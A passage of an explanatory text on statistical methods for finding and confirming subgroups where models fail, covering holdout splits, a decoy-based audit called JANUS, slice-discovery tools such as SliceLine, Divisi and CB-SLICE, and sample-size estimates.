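The analyst has to keep the cut points from the search when testing on the holdout set. If the search chose 38.2 and 61.5 thousand tokens, the test has to use exactly that range, even if a slightly different one looks worse in the holdout set. Searching the 500 holdout questions again for the best interval would produce a support difference above 13 points half the time even if length had no effect. Cut points that don't depend on errors, such as medians, should also come from the search half. Questions about the same document should be in the same half, because otherwise one misread document could produce the same pattern in both.

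The holdout set also gives a fairer estimate of how badly the model performs in the region. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) simulated trials with 1,000 people for finding subgroups and another 500 for estimating their effects. Confidence intervals from the separate sample contained the true effect at least the intended 95% of the time. Methods that used the same people for both steps did poorly unless they shrank the estimated effects.

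The disadvantage is that both steps have less data, and the result can depend on the split. For example, a rare kind of question might end up almost entirely in one half. Estimates from small samples are also still imprecise with a holdout set. Yang and colleagues resampled their data 300 times and found that scores varied much more for subgroups with fewer than 50 training cases than for larger ones, on both training and held-out cases.

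### Boundaries that move

A region can be real even if its reported edges are badly wrong. When the score is the support difference, the search looks for the range with the most errors above the number predicted by the overall rate of 20%. In the main example, extending the range by ten questions outside the region lowers this excess by one error on average, and chance varies the count by about one. The reported edges will therefore usually be within about ten questions, or one thousand tokens, of the true ones.

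Extending the weaker region's range by 100 questions reduces the number of extra errors by only three on average, while chance varies the count by almost four. So the search could easily report a range that ends at 70,000 tokens instead of 60,000.

Resampling can show how well established each part of a reported range is. The analyst draws 1,000 questions with replacement from the original 1,000, repeats the search, and records the edges of the range it finds. After a few hundred rounds, the analyst can calculate how often the range included each length. If almost every round includes 50,000 tokens but only half include 65,000, the middle of the region is much better established than its upper edge.

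León and Anderson point out that the meaning of such a test depends on where the candidates come from. If the possible cut points stay fixed, each round compares the same subgroups. If a tree or another model creates new candidates each time, the rounds measure the stability of the entire procedure and may reveal little about the particular subgroup the analyst wants to report.

The search method that León and Anderson use also checks each candidate subgroup for consistency by repeatedly splitting it into two random halves. It keeps the subgroup only if both halves show the effect in, for example, 90% of the splits. This helps exclude effects that depend on a few unusual cases. But neither kind of resampling proves that a region is real, because a chance cluster of errors in the original data will reappear in most resamples.

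### JANUS, an audit with decoys and a holdout set

Repantis and colleagues combined several of these ideas in JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns to report. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question needs a long chain of lookups". The analyst fixes the rule for choosing these properties before looking at the errors. For each property, JANUS calculates the error rate among cases with the property minus the error rate among cases without it.

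JANUS then creates *decoys* by taking a property at random and shuffling its yes-or-no values among the cases in the search half. A decoy keeps the same number of yeses as the original property but has no real connection to the errors. For a threshold τ, JANUS estimates the share of false findings as

estimated false share = (L / K) × D(τ) / R(τ)

Here L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys whose difference is at least τ in either direction. JANUS picks the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, it can select six properties if at most 12 decoys reach the threshold.

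JANUS then checks the selected properties on the holdout half. It confirms a property only if the difference there has the same direction and is at least 10 points. This is a reporting rule, not a significance test.

In the controlled test of 160 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables. JANUS searched 80 questions, held out the other 80, and confirmed six of ten properties:

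| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference, search half | Difference, holdout half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 points | +42 points |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusable names | 70% | 31.4% | +44 points | +34 points |
| Long chain, confusable names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 points | +42 points |
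| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 points | +30 points |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50% | −25 points | −30 points |

The first five contrast sets all include the long chain, so they are evidence of one weakness rather than five. In several of the errors, the model returned a code from partway along the chain. The three largest differences all shrank in the holdout half, as expected from the winner's curse, but remained large.

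Repantis and colleagues also split the same recorded answers in 200 other ways. JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 splits, but the combination of three features in only 132. These repetitions show how much the results depend on the split, but they don't add new evidence about the model.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on the two public benchmarks. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model made 66 errors on 150 questions, and JANUS tested 7 properties. On LongBench v2, the model made 59 errors on 115 questions, and JANUS tested 41 properties.

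Standard methods did just as well. With the same holdout rule, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% confirmed the same six properties in the controlled test and none on the benchmarks. Max correction at 5% confirmed three and none. To compare false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every finding was false. They also simulated data with one real pattern to see how large a gap JANUS could detect:

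| Audit | Cases searched / held out | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | True gap for about 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 80 / 80 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 / 75 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55 / 60 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 46–47 points |

The higher rate on LongBench v2 comes largely from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, JANUS can select a single property only if no decoy shows as large a difference. If no property is truly linked to failure, and all 141 properties and decoys are equally likely to show the largest difference, one of the 41 properties will rank first 29% of the time. In the shuffled data, JANUS selected at least one property 23% of the time before the holdout check. In a separate run, raising the number of decoys to 1,000 cut the rate of false reports after the check from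 8.4% to 3.7%.

If a property raised the true error rate from 40% to 55%, JANUS would confirm it less than 10% of the time in any of the three audits. Finding nothing on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses there. More data would not help JANUS confirm the smallest weaknesses, because a true gap of exactly 10 points passes the holdout rule only about half the time, even in a very large sample.

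Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine, a search tool for high-error subgroups, on the same answers. It found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall. One LongBench v2 group had shorter documents, high word overlap between question and document, and few names. SliceLine searched combinations that JANUS never tested, and nobody checked its groups on a holdout set, so they could be real weaknesses or chance results.

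If numerical features are split at the median, as in the benchmark audits, JANUS would also miss the failure region in the 1,000-question example, no matter how many questions were added. An analyst could instead divide length into ten bins and give JANUS all 55 runs of adjacent bins as properties, though this would mean testing more candidates.

### How many cases an evaluation needs

An evaluator can estimate the size of the holdout set in advance. Suppose the search will produce five candidates, so each needs a p-value below 0.01, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of confirming a real region. A standard approximation is

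n = (2.58 × √V₀ + 0.84 × √V₁)² / (r₁ − r₀)²

V₀ = p(1 − p) / [s(1 − s)]

V₁ = r₁(1 − r₁) / s + r₀(1 − r₀) / (1 − s)

Here s is the region's share of all cases, r₁ and r₀ are the error rates inside and outside it, and p is the overall error rate. If the model fails on 10% of cases outside the region, the holdout set needs roughly these sizes:

| Error rate in the region | Region covers 20% of cases | Region covers 5% of cases |
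|---|---|---|
| 20% | 840 | 2,650 |
| 30% | 250 | 740 |
| 60% | 50 | 130 |

With an equal split, the whole evaluation needs twice as many cases. The figures also assume that the search found the correct edges. The bottom row is optimistic because it leaves about ten cases or fewer in the region. A benchmark of 150 questions can therefore reveal a severe weakness that affects a fifth of its inputs, but not a doubling of the error rate in a small subgroup.

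An evaluator can confirm a suspected failure region with far fewer cases by writing new questions for it than by enlarging the whole test. Suppose the model's error rate is 20% in the region and 10% elsewhere, and the region covers 5% of ordinary cases. Confirming the difference takes about 2,650 ordinary cases, but only about 590 new questions if half come from inside the region and half from outside.

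## Tools that search for high-error subgroups, and what tests of them show

Most programs that look for a model's weak spots work much like STUCCO, although they don't use the term "contrast set". They build conjunctions of conditions, skip those that can't qualify, and score the rest. Slice Finder (2018), SliceLine (2021) and DivExplorer (2021) established this approach for machine-learning models. Newer tools search faster, treat continuous features more flexibly, or work on images and texts without recorded features.

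### How the tools score a subgroup

Slice Finder compares the average loss in a subgroup S with the average loss in the rest of the data, S′. The loss can be a graded measure of error, or simply 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* defines the effect size as

φ = √2 × (average loss in S − average loss in S′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

where σ² is the variance of the loss. This is a close relative of Cohen's d. A subgroup has to reach a minimum effect size and pass Welch's t-test for a difference in averages. Slice Finder then lists the subgroups with the fewest conditions first, and larger ones before smaller ones. The effect size affects the order only when two subgroups tie on both.

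Sagadeeva and Boehm, who developed SliceLine, put error and size into a single score:

score = α × (error rate in S / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in S − 1)

The first part raises the score of subgroups with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small subgroups. The analyst chooses α, which sets the balance between the two parts. The full data set scores 0.

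DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis introduced in *Looking for Trouble* (2021), uses the simplest measure. Its divergence is the error rate in the subgroup minus the overall error rate, and a minimum size excludes very small subgroups. The three measures give different results for the subgroups of the 1,000-question example:

| Subgroup | Effect size (Slice Finder) | Score at α = 0.95 (SliceLine) | Score at α = 0.99 (SliceLine) | Divergence (DivExplorer) |
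|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length above 40 and at most 60 | 1.23 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 40 points |
| Question contains a number | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 points |
| Question asks for a drug dose | 2.02 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 70 points |

A small change in α moves the ten dose questions from last place to first in SliceLine's ranking, so an analyst who uses SliceLine should try several values of α. Slice Finder would list the length range above the dose questions because the length range contains more cases, even though its effect size is smaller.

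*Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics* (2023) describes a more general approach, which gives every case a weight and looks for a simple region where the sum or average of the weights is as high as possible. If each failure in the example has a weight of 0.8 and each success a weight of −0.2, the sum for the length range is 120 × 0.8 − 80 × 0.2 = 80. This is the number of extra errors, so maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the support difference. With other weights, the same search can find regions where two models differ most.

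DivExplorer also divides a subgroup's divergence among its conditions using Shapley values, a method from game theory that gives each condition its average contribution over all the orders in which the conditions could be added. In the version of the example where topic explains the effect of length, the error rate is 20% overall, 68% for law, 60% for the length range and 68% for both together. Adding law first raises the rate by 48 points and adding it second raises it by 8, so its share is 28 points. Adding length first raises the rate by 40 points and adding it second doesn't change it, so its share is 20 points, even though length has no effect on the error rate within either topic. Shapley values divide up an association, so they can't show which condition causes the errors.

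### How they search

Slice Finder's main search checks conjunctions level by level, but never extends one that already qualifies. This favours short descriptions and can hide the worst subgroups. In the earlier example, the model fails 60% of the time under each of two conditions and 90% of the time when both hold. Each condition would qualify on its own, so Slice Finder would never report the combination. STUCCO's filter for surprising results hides the same subgroup for a different reason.

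Slice Finder can also train a decision tree to separate a model's errors from its correct predictions. To compare the two searches, its developers planted weaknesses in artificial data by choosing random subgroups and flipping each label in them with 50% probability. The level-by-level search recovered the affected cases more accurately than the tree, which can't return overlapping subgroups. Clustering similar cases did much worse than either. But the planted subgroups were conjunctions of ready-made intervals, which are what the level-by-level search looks for, so the test doesn't show how well it finds a weakness whose edges fall inside an interval.

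The developers also ran the search on samples of census records. The subgroups found in a sample of 1 in 128, or about 230 people, still had an accuracy of 0.88 when compared with those from the full data. The developers assumed here that every subgroup was statistically significant, so the result gives little indication of how many subgroups found among 230 people would pass a significance test.

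SliceLine searches exhaustively but skips subgroups that can't reach a high score. As in STUCCO, the counts for shorter conjunctions limit the score of any longer conjunction built from them. SliceLine does the counting with operations on large matrices, which computers perform quickly. Its score doesn't include a significance test.

DivExplorer uses frequent-pattern mining, a family of algorithms that list every conjunction above a minimum size, and then calculates the divergence of each one. The search doesn't miss any large subgroup, but the list can become very long when there are many features.

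*Divisi* (2025) avoids listing every possible conjunction by drawing a sample of cases (100 by default) and considering only conjunctions that at least one of them satisfies. For each sampled case, it scores individually each condition that the case meets, keeps the best 50, and extends them by one condition. It repeats these steps with the longer conjunctions, up to a maximum length. An analyst interested in errors can sample only from the failures.

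We can calculate how likely such a sample is to miss a subgroup. The dose questions make up 4.5% of the failures in the example. In a large data set with the same proportions, 100 randomly drawn failures would include at least one dose question with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99

If the sample came from all cases, of which only 1% are dose questions, the probability would be 0.63. Neither figure depends on the size of the data set, so the sample doesn't have to grow with it. The subgroup can still drop out later if its conditions don't score well enough on their own.

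On census records with 12 features and an airline survey with 22, Divisi took about as long to run as a search modelled on Slice Finder. On 200,000 restaurant and business reviews with 2,000 features, Divisi was up to 100 times faster. A search modelled on DivExplorer needed too much memory to run on the reviews. Divisi gains this speed by giving up the guarantee of finding the best subgroups, and it found more of them when the sample was larger.

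Divisi can rank subgroups by several measures at once. One of them, the interaction effect, divides a subgroup's error rate by the highest error rate of any shorter version of its description. This ratio is 1.5 for the hidden subgroup with an error rate of 90%, and 1 for "topic is law and length is above 40 and at most 60", where length adds nothing. Divisi reduces the winner's curse by searching one part of the data and displaying results from another, whereas Slice Finder relies on alpha-investing.

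The developers tried Divisi on 38,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers from language models. Each prompt came with two answers, which people or models had labelled as safe or unsafe. The developers sorted the words of the prompts into 5,000 clusters and recorded which clusters each prompt contained. A search of 75,000 cases took about six seconds. Both answers were unsafe for 84% of the prompts that contained words such as "enforcement" and words such as "law". The rate was 80% for the "enforcement" cluster alone and 52% for the "law" cluster alone, so most of the effect came from the "enforcement" cluster, and the interaction effect was only 1.05.

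### What happens to continuous features

All four tools need continuous features to be divided into intervals before they can count examples. Slice Finder's level-by-level search uses bins such as quantiles, and Divisi requires every feature to have a limited set of values. In a test on census data, Slice Finder searched for the weaknesses of a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The first subgroup it returned was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. Bay and Pazzani had found the same weakness in a different model 18 years earlier.

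Two of the next four results were "capital gain is $3,103" and "capital gain is $4,386", which covered 94 and 67 people. Each is a single value of a continuous feature, and neither shows whether the model also fails at $3,500. A range would be more useful, like the one *Differential Subgroup Discovery* found for capital gains.

Slice Finder's decision tree chooses its own cut points, but its results on the same data were not clearly better. One of the groups it found contained seven unmarried people with limited education and capital gains from $7,298 up to $8,614, and another contained five people. The developers named better discretisation as a goal for future work.

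Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro addressed this problem in *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (2023), a successor to DivExplorer. Their method builds a small decision tree for each continuous feature and keeps the intervals from every level, not only the final ones. For example, a tree for length might split at 40 and then split the longer inputs at 60, so the search could use both "above 40" and "above 40 and at most 60". The wider interval is useful when combined with other conditions, because a narrower one might leave too few cases to reach the minimum size. Pastor and colleagues found that this method identified unusual subgroups better than a single set of bins did, and that its results depended less on the settings.

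The cut points still come from one feature at a time, so the method would probably miss the boundary at 50 in the earlier example of long legal texts and short texts on other topics.

### Rules for when a model is wrong

The closest link between contrast set mining and the search for high-error subgroups is that two people at Facebook worked on both. Vijayaraghavan Murali and Satish Chandra worked on continuous contrast set mining for crash reports, and then on the method of Cito and colleagues, which describes where a model mispredicts.

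Buchwinkler explains that the program marks each prediction as right or wrong and generates simple conditions. A categorical feature gives conditions such as "topic is law" and "topic is not law". A numeric feature gives conditions such as "length is at most 40" and "length is above 40", with cut points from equal-frequency bins. A beam search then combines conditions into a rule, scoring rules mainly on precision but also rewarding recall and penalising length. After finding a rule, the program removes the cases that the rule covers and searches the rest, repeating until the rules together cover as many errors as the analyst wants.

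Precision is the error rate among the cases a rule covers, and recall is the rule's support among the failures. The method therefore looks for much the same thing as contrast set mining but weights a high error rate more heavily. It fixes its cut points before the search, though its one-sided conditions let it join neighbouring bins.

Removing covered cases also gives some protection against misleading features. When topic explains the effect of length, "topic is law" has a precision of 68% and a recall of 85%, so the program chooses it first. Among the 750 questions that remain, the error rate is 4% both inside and outside the length range, so length would not appear in a second rule.

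Cito and colleagues evaluated the method in case studies at Facebook. One examined Bug2Commit, a model that matches bug reports to code changes, and led to the finding about long crash traces described earlier. Eberlein and colleagues report that in another, the rules showed that the Oncall Recommendation model relied on an outdated feature that added noise to its rankings. This helped engineers identify and suppress the problematic conditions. These cases are good evidence that the rules can be useful, but they don't establish how often the rules are useful.

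Eberlein and colleagues, who include Cito, later measured the method on 11 public data sets and compared it with a faster version of their own. Their version first trains a random forest to predict the errors and keeps only the three features that contribute most. It then takes its rules from decision trees that are two conditions deep. One data set concerns changes to Python programs and whether they will conflict. The typical results on held-out cases were:

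| | Original method | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among cases the rules cover | 17% | 34% |
| Share of all errors the rules cover | 48% | 62% |
| Computing time | 32 minutes | 1.6 seconds |

Eberlein and colleagues put the accuracy of good models on this task at about 95%. If the tested model had a 5% error rate, the new rules covered about 9% of the cases and had a support difference of about 56 points, compared with about 35 for the old rules. The model would still have been right on about two-thirds of the cases that the new rules flagged.

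The faster version achieved a significantly better balance of precision and recall on 10 of the 11 data sets. Keeping only three features made the original method faster but no more accurate overall, so most of the improvement came from the decision trees. The gain was sometimes tiny, and every model tested was a random forest. Selecting features first could also discard a feature that matters only for a small but severe weakness.

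One of the new rules covers the middle of a feature's range. A model of hotel bookings made 85% of its errors on bookings placed between 7.5 and 228.5 days ahead, where its error rate was 20%. Errors are concentrated in that range only if it contains less than 85% of all bookings.

### Images and texts without recorded features

A photograph has no recorded topic or difficulty score. One way to find subgroups of images is to cluster them by their internal representation in a neural network and describe the clusters afterwards. Another is to have a model tag each image and then search combinations of tags, much as contrast set mining would. Tags are yes-or-no features, so "partly hidden by a car" doesn't show how much is hidden.

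*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for weaknesses in models that locate objects in images. It records how well a description fits, not only whether it fits. A language model first suggests what might make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, also describes a sample of image regions, and the language model turns properties that recur in those descriptions into further hypotheses.

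The vision-language model then judges whether each hypothesis fits each object. It assigns raw scores z to the words "yes" and "no", and the method converts them into a matching score between 0 and 1:

c = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]

If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", c is 0.88. Zhang and colleagues then test whether errors become more common as c rises. They keep objects with a score above 0.5, sort them, and move a window along the list. Within each window, they fit a straight line to the errors as a function of c. A hypothesis passes if the steepest slope in any window exceeds 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in c.

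This resembles continuous contrast set mining because it uses a feature's values without binning them, apart from the cut at 0.5. Assuming a trend in one direction is also more reasonable for a matching score than for length. For example, if darkness causes the errors, images that match "at night" better should be harder.

The test itself is weak, however. It accepts a rise in a single window, even if the error rate falls in the next. Slopes in small windows are also sensitive to chance. Suppose five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the model fails only on the last two. The slope is then 30, or 150 times the threshold. Larger windows reduce this problem, but the method still picks the steepest of many slopes. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version with a significance test, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05.

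To evaluate the method, they built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 kinds of failure, half for object detection and half for segmentation (marking an object's exact outline). Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. On detection, an average of 73% of the ten highest-ranked results for each kind of failure were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method.

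The benchmark is cleaner than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' wrong predictions with the correct answers when the error belonged to none of the 42 types. In practice, a tool has to distinguish weaknesses from scattered errors. Checking only the ten highest-ranked results also does not show how well a description fits the rest.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from the model itself. It uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand and then base the final answer on those predictions. A model for skin images might predict "asymmetry" and "dark skin" before predicting whether a mark is a melanoma, a form of skin cancer.

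For each error, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how far the final answer moves:

T = (1 − ĉ) × KL(answer if absent ‖ original answer) + ĉ × KL(answer if present ‖ original answer)

Here ĉ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of answer probabilities. If changing "asymmetry" doesn't change the diagnosis probabilities, T is zero. The method keeps the concepts with the highest average T for each correct answer and clusters the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which errors belong to it.

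To decide which clusters are worth examining, CB-SLICE scores each one on how often its errors lead to the same wrong answer and how similar its concept predictions are, and it lowers the score of very small clusters. Konforti and colleagues report that the method recovered known biases better than earlier ones on several benchmarks. Its descriptions refer to concepts the model used, whereas a separate captioning model might mention something irrelevant to the error. However, the method only works on models with this design.

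CB-SLICE also clusters only failures, so an analyst would have to count the successes that share a concept such as "dark skin" before calling that concept a failure region.

### When the description fits more cases than the slice

People usually act on a description of a cluster, not on its list of images. An engineer who sees a cluster of images where the model missed bicycles in the dark will conclude that the model is bad at night. That conclusion can be wrong even if the model failed on every image in the cluster.

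Suppose a model misses the bicycle in 200 of 1,000 photographs. A tool returns a slice of 20 photographs, nearly all taken at night, and the model fails on 16 of them, or 80%. An engineer might conclude that the model does much worse at night, but this is almost entirely false. The data contain 200 night photographs, and the model fails on 44 of them, or 22%, compared with 19.5% of the other 800. The tool used the errors to choose the 20 photographs, and the engineer never saw the roughly 180 other night photographs. The 20 may also share something the engineer did not mention, such as wet roads or cropped wheels.

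In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices from two slice discovery algorithms and asked them to form hypotheses about where an image model did badly. The researchers checked whether the hypotheses were correct, rather than whether the slices had high error rates. The algorithms gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but the participants had difficulty forming correct hypotheses from the images. Benchmarks that score only the slices would not measure this difficulty.

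The remedy is to write down the description, collect all cases that fit it, and measure their error rate. The matching cases from outside the original slice are the most informative. If the data contain too few of these, the analyst can collect or write new ones. GH-ESD is designed to work in this order, starting with the description and then scoring every object against it.

A contrast set on recorded features has no such gap at first, because its conditions determine exactly which cases belong to it. Paraphrasing those conditions can create one. If an analyst reports "length is above 40 and at most 60" as "medium-length inputs", a colleague might test inputs of 30 thousand tokens and find an error rate of only 10%.

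*Divisi* includes a later study of how people use such rules. Thirteen data scientists each spent about an hour with a survey of 129,880 airline passengers. One task was to find where a model made errors in predicting satisfaction. Eight participants noticed that it often failed on customers outside the loyalty programme, and seven noticed the same for people who gave several neutral ratings. Using the tool also corrected some expectations about the survey. One participant had expected delays to be the main cause of dissatisfaction, but found after testing a rule for long delays that other factors mattered more.

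Participants could switch conditions on and off and see how the error rate changed, and many used this to check what each condition contributed. Five still wondered whether some features appeared by chance or only because they were correlated with others. The study did not compare the tool with another or assess whether the participants' conclusions were right, so its results don't show whether exact rules solve the problem that Johnson and colleagues found.

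### What good features contribute

Slice Finder's results on credit card fraud are hard to interpret because the data set hides the original measurements behind names such as V14. The first result was a range of V14 from about −3.7 to −1.0, with 98 transactions and an effect size of 0.45. A program could use this range to send transactions to a human, but nobody could tell from it what kind of purchase the model gets wrong. Engineers at Facebook could see a remedy from the long crash traces because they knew what a crash trace was.

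Even meaningful features can have unhelpful values. Four participants in the Divisi study found "neutral" ratings hard to act on and wanted to remove them or merge them with another category. Another example in the paper is laboratory results labelled low, normal or high. A value that is normal for one patient can be extreme for the population, so a fixed cut-off may put that patient in the wrong subgroup.

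For texts and images, another model often has to measure the features, and its mistakes weaken the contrast. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions require reasoning about time, and the tested model fails on 60% of these and 10% of the others. A second model labels the questions and is right 90% of the time for both kinds. It labels 180 questions as about time, but only 90 of them are. The tested model's error rate on those 180 is (54 + 9) / 180, or 35%. More questions would make that figure more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 60%. Checking a sample of the 180 by hand would show that about half are mislabelled.
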